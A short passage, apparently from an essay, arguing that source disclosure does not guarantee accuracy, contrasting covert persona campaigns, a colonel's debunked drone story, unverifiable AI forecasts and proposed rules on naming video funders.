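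Disclosure was not a reliable sign of accuracy either. The Chinese operators used invented people to make a defensible argument about electricity, while Colonel Hamilton gave a false account under his own name and rank. Fact-checkers could deal with the drone story within days because they could check whether the event had happened. They could not check Shumer's or Coxon's forecast in the same way. A rule requiring creators to name whoever funds a video would help viewers judge the Build American AI posts, but it would have made no difference to the drone story, whose source was already known.
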